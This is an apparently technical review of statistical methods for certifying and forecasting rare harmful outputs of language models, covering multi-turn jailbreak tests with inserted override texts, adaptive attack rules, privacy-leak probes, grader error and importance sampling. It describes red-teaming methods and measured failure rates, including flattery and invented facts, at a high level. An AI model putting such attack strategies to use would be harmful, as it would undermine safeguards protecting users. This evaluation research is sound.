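- **Random:** It picks uniformly from all 100 questions. Before each one, with probability 20%, it inserts a jailbreak text, which is a passage meant to override the model's safety training.
- **Path:** It picks the last question uniformly and works backwards along the edges, so that neighbouring questions are related.
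- **Targeted path:** It does the same, but the last question must be similar to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** It moves forward along the edges. If the model answers, the program favours questions closer to the goal, and if the model refuses, it favours questions further away.

Each specification combines a goal and a rule. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations with each model for each specification. GPT-4o graded the replies, and a conversation counted as a failure if any reply achieved the harmful goal. They calculated a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate. The table gives the medians of the intervals' lower and upper ends across the goals in each category, in percent.

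| Category | Model | Random | Path | Targeted path | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7 | 0.1–10.6 | 1.3–16.5 | 0.5–13.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5 | 7.2–29.1 | 4.5–24.3 | 10.1–33.7 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8 | 11.6–35.9 | 19.5–45.7 | 14.6–40.3 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1 | 22.1–49.8 | 22.9–50.8 | 21.2–48.8 |
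| | Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1 | 31.8–60.7 | 43.2–71.8 | 45.2–73.5 |
| Cybercrime | Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |
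| | Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4's cybercrime results depend heavily on the rule for assembling the conversations. Its median interval is 2.8% to 20.5% under the random rule and 19.5% to 46.7% under the targeted path. These intervals correspond to between four and five failures in 50 conversations for the median goal under the random rule, and 16 under the targeted path. The two tests used the same model, goals, 100 questions per goal and grader, and differed only in the rule.

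No rule is harshest for every model. The random rule gave Claude Sonnet 4 its lowest cybercrime figures and DeepSeek-R1 its highest. Comparisons between models therefore depend on the rule. On chemical and biological goals, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large tie under the random rule, but DeepSeek-R1 looks much safer than Mistral Large under the adaptive rule.

### What the graph leaves out

For each goal, the random rule can produce about nine billion sequences of questions, even before adding jailbreak texts. But they all draw on the same list of 100 questions, so the region covers no more subject matter than the list does. When Wang and colleagues varied the list from 50 to 150 questions for one randomly chosen goal, the bounds changed only modestly. This suggests that 100 questions written by these three models are enough, but it provides no evidence about questions the models would not have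 written.

An interval of 40% to 60% means that the probability of drawing a sequence that can lead to a catastrophic reply is at least 40%. The paper also describes this as at least 40% of the possible sequences, which is true only if every sequence is equally likely. The path rules make some sequences much more likely than others, so a small number of likely sequences could account for most of the 40%.

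Wang and colleagues argue that fixed lists of conversations can greatly underestimate risk. To test this, they also ran fixed five-question sequences for each goal. The lower end of the certified range exceeded the failure rate on the fixed sequences by more than five percentage points in 173 of 1,632 cases, or 11%. The lower end is set low by design, so the true rate may have exceeded the fixed-sequence rate in many more cases. But the paper does not count the cases where the fixed sequences gave the higher rate, so it is hard to tell how often random sampling reveals more risk.

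### Medians of intervals and many intervals at once

Each entry in the table gives the median lower and upper ends of 28 or 40 separate 95% intervals. It doesn't bound the average failure rate across goals or the rate for any particular goal, which could be far outside it. If all 40 cybercrime intervals contained the true failure rates for their goals, the median of those rates would lie between the median ends. But if each interval had exactly a 95% chance of containing its goal's rate, all 40 would do so only 13% of the time. A few misses would hardly move a median, so the entries are probably reasonable bounds on the median rate. Nobody has calculated their confidence level, though, and it need not be 95%.

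An evaluator who wants the average failure rate can get a much narrower interval from the same data. Forty goals with 50 conversations each make 2,000 independent conversations. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of failures is within 3.0 percentage points of the average failure rate over those 40 goals, at 95% confidence. That interval is less than a quarter as wide as Claude Sonnet 4's 19.5% to 46.7%, but it covers only those 40 goals. A claim about cybercrime in general would require the goals to be a random sample from a wider set, and the evaluator would then have only 40 independent draws.

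Another problem is that the experiment produced 1,632 intervals, one for each combination of 68 goals, four rules and six models, and the paper mentions no correction for this number. If each interval has up to a 5% chance of being false, about 82 of them could be. A reader can still rely on the interval for a single specification chosen before seeing the results, but not on the interval for the most dangerous goal found by searching them, because that search tends to pick intervals that are too high by chance.

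The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error δ by the number of intervals. Each of the 1,632 intervals would then need a confidence level of about 99.997%. For 16 failures in 50 conversations, the interval would widen from 19.5–46.7% to 9.9–62.1%. For no failures, the upper end would rise from 7.1% to 19.9%. The large differences between models would still hold for many goals, but most statements about which goals are most dangerous for a given model would not.

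### Driving scenes and email addresses

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos, their specification language, to test models that answer questions about images. A Lumos program specifies what a driving scene contains, such as a barrier or an empty road, and a driving simulator renders it. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2-VL and Llava-1.5, on three yes-or-no questions in clear weather and heavy rain, using 200 samples for each combination.

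One question was whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. The 95% interval for Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in rain. The wrong answers advised against a turn the car could have made, although the abstract describes them as unsafe. In one example, the model's stated reason was poor visibility.

Rain improved both models' accuracy on another question, whether the car needed to stop. Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 49–61% to 79–90%, and Llava's from 19–30% to 58–71%. Both models may become more cautious in the rain. Llava's result in clear weather looks more worrying than Qwen2-VL's in the rain, because it is below the 50% expected from random guessing. In one scene with a barrier directly ahead, Llava answered that the road was clear. But the accuracy figure combines missed barriers with unnecessary stops, so it does not bound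 the rate of missed barriers, which are the dangerous error. A specification that covered only scenes with a barrier would bound that rate.

These tests produced only 12 intervals. With 200 samples, correcting for all 12 would raise the upper end of the interval for Qwen2-VL in the rain from 10% to about 12%, which is a small change given how large the effect is.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether language models reveal email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's emails. They wrote ten specifications, each combining one request for an address with randomly assembled text urging the model to comply, and drew 50 prompts from each. They ran BEAVER, the tree search that gives guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response has some property, on each prompt. They then combined each specification's 50 results into one interval for the probability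 that a response reveals no private address.

For Qwen3 4B, these intervals averaged 52% to 76% over the ten specifications, and the paper concludes with 95% confidence that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private information. The 24% comes from subtracting the average of the ten upper ends from 100%. That average is a valid bound if all ten intervals are true, but ten separate 95% intervals guarantee only 50% confidence that they all are. Using 99.5% intervals would have justified 95% confidence in the averaged bound, but the intervals would have been wider.

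When the researchers instead sampled one response per prompt, only 1% to 6% of responses revealed an address. They attribute the difference to the way the models choose their words. The sampled responses used the models' default settings, whereas BEAVER considers every possible response. A certificate for one choice of settings would therefore have been badly wrong for the other.

### Sampling only the prompts

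Wadhwa and colleagues have since applied BEAVER to a larger set of prompts. A prompt again counts as risky if the model violates the property more than 10% of the time. BEAVER classifies each prompt as risky or safe without sampling any responses, or leaves it undecided if the search ends too soon. Only the draw of the prompts is random, so the number classified as risky follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson interval bounds the share of prompts that BEAVER would classify as risky. This avoids the ambiguity of a test with one response per prompt.

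The privacy test paired each of 50 requests for Enron addresses with 200 adversarial system prompts to form a region of 10,000 prompts, then sampled 300 at random. Each of the five open models was risky on 145 to 162 of these. The lowest of the five lower confidence bounds was 42.6%, so for each model, we can be 95% confident that at least 42% of the prompts in the region are risky.

The confidence level applies to each model separately. Each lower bound has up to a 2.5% chance of being too high, so the statement holds for all five models together with at least 87.5% confidence. The lowest lower bound in the paper's 99% intervals is 40.8%, which holds for all five models with at least 97.5% confidence. The paper's introduction overstates the results by applying the 42% figure to all three tests. In the results table, the lowest lower bounds are 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text.

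Sampling was unnecessary because this region contains only 10,000 prompts. BEAVER averaged 0.4 seconds per privacy prompt with 32 running in parallel, so it could have classified them all in little more than an hour per model. This would have given an exact count, which needs no confidence level.

The count would still cover only those 50 requests. If the adversarial text made no difference and each request were either always risky or always safe, the 300 prompts would give about 50 independent observations for a claim about other Enron addresses. If 25 of the 50 requests were risky, the 95% interval would be 36% to 64%. The test also counts a leak whenever a response contains any of 3,294 listed addresses. Each request includes five other people's addresses at the same domain, so a model could sometimes guess the right address from the pattern without having memorised it, and the test would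 count that as a leak.

BEAVER counts an open prompt as not risky, so the lower ends of these intervals are valid bounds on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper ends are not. In the test of insecure code, BEAVER found Qwen3 30B risky on 97 prompts and safe on 57, and left 146 open. The published interval is 27% to 38%. If every open prompt were risky, the upper bound would be about 85%.

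### Small changes to one input

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) studies much smaller regions, each made up of slight variations on a single input, such as a sentence with some words replaced by near-synonyms. Its method, RoMA, estimates how often a variation changes the model's answer. It samples up to 1,000 variations of a sentence and records the model's confidence in its second choice for each one. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often the second choice would overtake the first. RoMA could in principle estimate failure rates too low to show up in the sample, but only if the normal curve also fits the extreme scores.

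To check RoMA's accuracy, Levy and colleagues compared it with Exact Count, a formal verification method that repeatedly divides the input space until it can calculate the exact share of failures. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small synthetic networks, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the true failure rate on all six. Those true rates were all between 10.6% and 95.4%, where an error of one point is minor, but for a failure rate of 1% the same error would be as large as the rate itself. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA estimated failure rates of 0.8% to 2.8%. Exact Count did not finish on any of these networks, so nobody knows how accurate those estimates are.

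Despite the paper's title, the language experiments used two versions of BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, to classify sentences as positive or negative. The classifications did not change under 97.2% and 96.6% of the word replacements. But the scores did not fit a normal distribution for 18% of the sentences with one version and 25% with the other. For typing errors, the scores did not fit even after the transformation. There were few enough possible one-letter errors to test them all, which gave exact rates of 94.6% and 93.8%, compared with estimates of 94.4% and 93.9% from a sample of 500 sentences. Levy and colleagues take this close match as a sign that RoMA can be useful even when the normal assumption fails. But any random sample of that size would probably have come about as close, and an evaluator can put a binomial bound on the failure rate around a sentence without assuming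 anything about the scores.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

All these bounds concern failures as the grader records them. Let p be the true failure rate. The grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. The flagged responses include real failures, which make up sp of all responses, and false alarms, which make up (1 − c)(1 − p). The observed failure rate is therefore

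a = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p), which gives p = (a + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, tested a grader that looks for sensitive information in responses. It caught 85% of real disclosures and passed 97% of harmless responses. Suppose this grader flags 12 of 300 responses, or 4%. The formula gives

p = (0.04 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.01/0.82 ≈ 1.2%.

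About nine of the 12 flags are probably false alarms. The 95% interval for the observed rate is 2.1% to 6.9%, and putting both ends through the formula gives 0% to 4.7% for the true rate. The real uncertainty is greater, because this calculation treats the sensitivity and specificity as known exactly when they are estimates from a labelled sample.

The formula also requires the grader to perform as well on the new responses as it did on the labelled ones. A grader's performance can vary a lot between datasets. With a simple hand-written prompt, GPT-4o mini missed 60% of the attacks in one of Jawad and colleagues' datasets and 29% in another. An evaluator who measured the sensitivity on one dataset and applied it to the other would make the wrong correction.

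False alarms add up over a conversation, so a grader that wrongly flags 3% of acceptable replies will flag 14% of harmless five-turn conversations if its mistakes are independent. GPT-4o must have done better than that on Claude Sonnet 4's replies about chemical and biological harms, since the median result was one flagged conversation in 50. It could have done worse on models that refuse less often, because refusals are easy to grade. Wang and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-4o's labels with human ones.

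To claim that a model fails often, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the grader's false alarm rate. If the grader flags a share a of all conversations and wrongly flags at most a share f of the harmless ones, the true failure rate is at least (a − f)/(1 − f), whatever the grader's sensitivity s. With f = 14%, DeepSeek-R1's median lower bound for cybercrime under the random rule would fall from 72.1% to about 67%, and Claude Sonnet 4's would fall from 2.8% to zero. To claim that a model is safe, an evaluator needs only a lower bound on the sensitivity, because the true failure rate is at most a/s.

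### Certifying the grader

Two papers from 2026 put confidence bounds on the graders themselves. Jawad and colleagues look for a system prompt that turns a general-purpose model into a guardrail whose missed-attack rate is below a chosen limit. One of their procedures generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and tests them on separate labelled examples. It calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on each candidate's missed-attack rate, with a Bonferroni correction for the 20 candidates. Among the candidates whose bound is within the limit, it picks the one that passes the most harmless inputs. At 90% confidence, certifying a missed-attack rate of at most 10% takes at least 22 attack examples for a single prompt and 51 for a pool of 20.

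This procedure found no certifiable prompt in four of 12 prompt-injection settings. A second procedure rewrites the prompts in response to earlier results, while restricting the information the search gets about the certification examples. It found a certifiable prompt in all 12 settings. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. However, stricter limits can block more harmless inputs. In one setting, reducing the permitted missed-attack rate from 30% to 10% cut the share of harmless inputs that got through from 86% to 58%.

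An evaluator could combine such a certificate with a test of the model. For graders of responses, Jawad and colleagues used a limit of 30%, which means a sensitivity of at least 70% at 90% confidence. As calculated earlier, that sensitivity raises the 95% bound after 520 clean draws from 0.57% to 0.82%. The chances of error, 10% and 5%, add up to 15%, so the confidence in the combined statement is at least 85%. The statement also assumes that the model's failures resemble those in the labelled examples, so the certificate would not cover a new kind of failure that the grader does not recognise.

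Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, instead bound a grader's overall error rate, the share of prompt-response pairs it labels wrongly. They fine-tune existing safety graders and use the same labelled examples for training and certification. Reusing examples would normally make the error rate look too low, so the bound includes a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what the fine-tuning changed. A change that takes few bits to describe cannot store much about individual examples. Their most compact change to an 8-billion-parameter grader takes 80 bits. With 792 labelled examples and no mistakes, the formula would give a 95% bound of about 8%, compared with 0.4% for a grader that had not been adjusted using those examples.

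On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 examples, the penalty for such a small change is almost zero. The bounds for five graders were between 16.9% and 22.6%, mainly because the graders disagreed with the labels about that often. Ordinary fine-tuning produced slightly more accurate graders, but describing the changes took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and the bound was 100%, which guarantees nothing.

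A bound on the overall error rate also limits the difference between the observed and true failure rates, because only wrong labels can make them differ. If a grader with a bound of 16.9% flags 20% of responses, the true failure rate is between 3.1% and 36.9%. This bound is too loose for rare failures, since the true rate could be as high as 16.9% even if the grader flagged nothing. A much lower error rate still wouldn't prove that a grader can detect rare failures. If 1% of responses are failures, a grader that passes everything is wrong only 1% of the time, but its sensitivity is zero.

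## How rare a failure a test can rule out or forecast

Even with a perfect grader, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million queries would almost never appear in such a test, but would occur thousands of times a day in deployment.

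### What a clean result is worth

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean test by comparing two hypotheses about the failure rate. In the main examples, the worse rate is p and the better one is p/2, because safety reports most often claim a reduction of 50%. After n prompts with no failures, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

This is the ratio from Wald's test with the failure count set to zero. Multiplying the prior odds of the worse rate by Λ gives the new odds.

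Suppose an evaluator considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After a clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Λ is 0.073, and the probability of the worse rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. At 0.01% and 0.005%, it stays above 49%. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts each standard of evidence requires:

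| Clean prompts needed | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a model with failure rate p to pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| To halve the odds of p against p/2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| To cut those odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| To cut those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The number of prompts in every row grows as 1/p, and it also depends on the alternative. If the alternative to a 1% failure rate were a model that never fails, 299 prompts without a failure would cut the odds of the 1% rate by a factor of 20. Against a 0.5% rate, cutting the odds by even a factor of 10 takes 458 prompts without a failure, because a run that long would be surprising at either rate.

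Kaur uses how bad each kind of mistake would be to decide how far the odds that a model is unsafe must fall before release. An evaluator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay should release the model only once the odds have fallen to 1 in 100. That takes 915 clean prompts when p is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean run, depending on the failure rates being compared. With 520 prompts and candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean run multiplies them by 0.77, a smaller shift. At much lower rates with the same ratio, one failure roughly doubles the odds and a clean run barely changes them. At 1% and 0.5%, a clean run is the stronger evidence. One failure in 520 then also favors the lower rate,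 by a factor of about seven, because we would expect about five failures at a 1% rate.

### Eight test suites and an assumed failure rate

Kaur applies these formulas to eight public test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of showing no failures on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

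Comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a test with AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the difference. The chance is 15% with the smallest suite and 59% with the largest. Raising it to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

These percentages describe only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the failure rates, based on sparse published estimates, and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". The suites also measure different things. The smallest count, 250, refers to the harmless prompts in XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should answer. The largest suite consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit shows that a suite of this size can certify a failure rate of 1% but not 0.01%, and it provides no evidence about any real model's failure rate.

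Kaur also argues that no feasible test can certify sufficiently rare failures. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds once p is below about 0.0014%. But that limit is an assumption about cost, and Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million responses from a small model for their study of waiting times. Still, the limit applies to independent trials, and independent prompts are harder to get than responses.

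A more skilled test can do better than a longer one. Suppose an expert's campaign of adaptive attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are divided by nine. Getting the same reduction from passive prompts would take about 4,400 of them when p is 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the formula. To use it, a laboratory would have to run the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable, and almost no laboratory reports the success rate against a model known to be unsafe.

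### Prompts that share a template

Evaluators often get large numbers of prompts by filling in a small number of templates. Responses to prompts from one template tend to pass or fail together, so each extra prompt adds less information than a prompt from a new template would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. Their standard correction is the design effect, which Kish set out in 1965:

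design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between templates. The effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect. Confidence intervals widen by a factor of the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

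For example, if ρ is 0.1, 500 prompts made from 20 templates, with 25 prompts each, have a design effect of 3.4 and an effective sample size of 147. The effective sample size would be 500 if ρ were 0 and 20 if it were 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a standard error that adjusts between these extremes based on the correlations in the data. The paper recommends it for benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages.

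The loss can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 responses, an average of 20 per prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The correction does not apply to every comparison. Comparisons between models were more precise because each model answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancelled out.

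When no response fails, the scores don't vary, so the evaluator cannot estimate ρ from them and has to assume a value. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which is valid only for a count of independent trials. In the example with 20 templates, doing so gives a 95% upper bound of 2.0% when there are no failures. The alternative is a beta-binomial model, which draws each template's failure rate from a beta distribution and gives about 1.2% with ρ fixed at 0.1. Treating all 500 prompts as independent (ρ = 0) gives 0.6%, and treating each template as one observation (ρ = 1) gives 14%. The bound therefore depends more on the assumed ρ than on the choice of formula.

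The correction is unnecessary when the claim covers only the 20 templates and a program picks one at random for every prompt, because those draws are i.i.d. from the region the templates define. The clustering matters when the evaluator treats the 20 templates as a sample of all the ways people might ask.

Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster. The Claude 2 model card from 2023 lists 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each, but leaves the unit unclear. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one response was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses among the 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were affected, which suggests a strong correlation among responses to the same prompt. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact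 count of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

An evaluator needs more information than n pass-or-fail results provide to learn about failures rarer than roughly one in n. Jones and colleagues get it by measuring each query's elicitation probability, their name for the per-prompt failure probability q(x). When a thousand queries all pass, the results don't show whether a few were much more likely to fail than the others.

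The method estimates how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which −ln(−ln Q(n)) increases linearly with ln n when n is large. They fit this line to the ten highest values in the evaluation set and extend it to larger n.

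If Q(n) is written as 10^(−k), the assumption is that each tenfold increase in n multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−9), and one in 1,000 has one above 10^(−6). The factor is two thirds, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has a probability above 10^(−4), and one in 100,000 has one above about 0.2%. If the first measurement had been 10^(−8), the last forecast would have been about 0.04%. Small errors in the fitted values therefore grow as the line is extrapolated to larger n.

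To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most experiments, they calculated the probability that the model would respond with one particular harmful sentence, because this takes only a single pass through the model. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

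These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger evaluation sets, and 86% were within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000 queries.

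A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted any response that contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Part of the improvement probably comes from the narrower range of probabilities, since 100 responses per query are too few to measure probabilities much below 1%.

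Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a deployment. This chance can be high even when no single query is especially risky. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

All these results are forecasts without a confidence level. The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set, with queries for both drawn from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. Their application to automated red-teaming is a reason for caution, because its forecasts were slightly too high and the error grew with the extent of the extrapolation.

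The more serious risk is a failure that does not affect the ten highest values. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply, while similar phrases have no effect. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries would miss that phrase 98% of the time. The fitted line would then match the ordinary queries well but would not reflect the exception.

### Reweighting samples from an altered model

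Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Each model answered each request first with its most predictable response, and then with 10,000 random responses. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.0% to 27% for Phi-4. For many of these requests, harmful responses were far too rare to show up in a test with one response per prompt.

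To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful responses more often, and sample from the copy. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose 100 of the copy's 500 responses are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely than the copy to produce each of them. The estimate for the original is

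(100 × 1/2,000)/500 = 1/10,000.

With 500 responses from the original itself, the evaluator would have had only a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

Over many repetitions, such estimates average out to the true probability, provided the copy can produce every harmful response that the original can. In the experiments, the estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked when Angell and colleagues tested two models for flattery and invented facts, with 20 leading questions for each behaviour.

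A method that is right on average can still give unreliable individual estimates. If the original model fails in two ways and the altered copy almost never fails in the second way, most runs will include only failures of the first kind, and their estimates will be too low. Very rarely, a run will include a failure of the second kind with an enormous weight, and its estimate will be far too high. It is impossible to tell from the samples in an ordinary run that the second kind is missing. Budde and colleagues found the same problem with rare large scores.

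Direct sampling can check the estimates only down to about one in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 responses contains one failure on average but has a 37% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues left out of the comparison any request for which direct sampling found no failures. They also publish estimates too low for any feasible number of direct samples to confirm, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4's response to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

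The grader's false alarms set another limit. If the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, a model that never fails still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 responses. Some of the rise to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B could come from such errors. An estimated failure rate of one in 10,000 has little meaning unless the false alarm rate is much lower. Measuring such a low false alarm rate takes tens of thousands of labelled harmless responses.

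Each estimate applies only to a prompt's exact wording, so a low estimate is poor evidence even about paraphrases of that prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, and the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For the request estimated at 5 in a trillion, the most harmful rewrite had an estimate of 0.15%.

The researchers then used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they describe the split as random, and with 25 rewrites of each request, almost every request would have had versions on both sides. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict results for new paraphrases of requests already in the sample, which is easier than predicting results for new requests.

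Importance sampling of this kind requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator cannot use it on a closed model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, not an altered copy. It periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

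### Learning which inputs fail

The same reweighting works for prompts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, study templates for school mathematics problems, each of which generates about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. Direct sampling would take about ten million samples to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. But the failures cluster in particular versions. On one template, about finding a fraction of a number of balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from versions in which the fraction was 2/7.

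The program first fills the blanks uniformly at random. After each round, it makes the fillers that appeared in failures more likely, and corrects for this by giving prompts that contain them less weight. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer responses than uniform sampling to get an equally narrow interval, but the gain was much smaller where failures were more scattered. Among models with over 99.9% accuracy, estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would not detect.

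Kim and colleagues could check their 99% confidence intervals because they had collected responses to every version of each template. An evaluator with a billion prompts could not check intervals this way. The method also depends on finding failures. If the first round has none, the program has no basis for changing its sampling, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures. When a test finds no failures, the method therefore cannot lower the upper bound on the failure rate.

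The method also doesn't help much with failures of a different kind from those already found. As a safeguard, the program draws some of its prompts from the original distribution. Suppose that share is a tenth, and that another group of failures lies among prompts the learned distribution avoids. If that group has a probability of 0.01%, ruling it out takes about 30,000 draws from the original distribution, or 300,000 draws in total. The method estimates the known failures more precisely, but here it needs ten times as many draws to rule out others.

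### Reaching the tail in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of rare events in closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only prompts and responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities.

One experiment estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, gives a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. A tenth of the first 1,000 prompts led to responses of at least 878 tokens. The program made small random changes to those prompts, keeping only changes that still led to at least 878 tokens, until it had 1,000 such prompts. It then repeated this step with the top tenth of the new set, which reached at least 1,719 tokens, and again with the top tenth of the next set,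 which reached at least 8,118. In the last set, about a third reached 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%, and it took 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent prompts would have produced about one response that long.

The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. In nearly all the extreme cases, the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text. The two models' estimates differ by a factor of about 40, though the models ran at different reasoning settings.

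The input distribution is artificial. The program picks a random point in a mathematical space and uses the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model to convert it into a string of 40 tokens. The distribution is exactly reproducible, but people would type few of these strings. Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For instance, Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong responses to 55% of prompts with one surrogate and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues state that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

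The researchers compared the method with direct sampling in four cases. In each, the method's average estimate over five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They don't claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. For the two closed models, they published single estimates without confidence intervals. These models also generated text by random sampling, whereas the method's definition of the failure rate assumes that each prompt always gets the same response.

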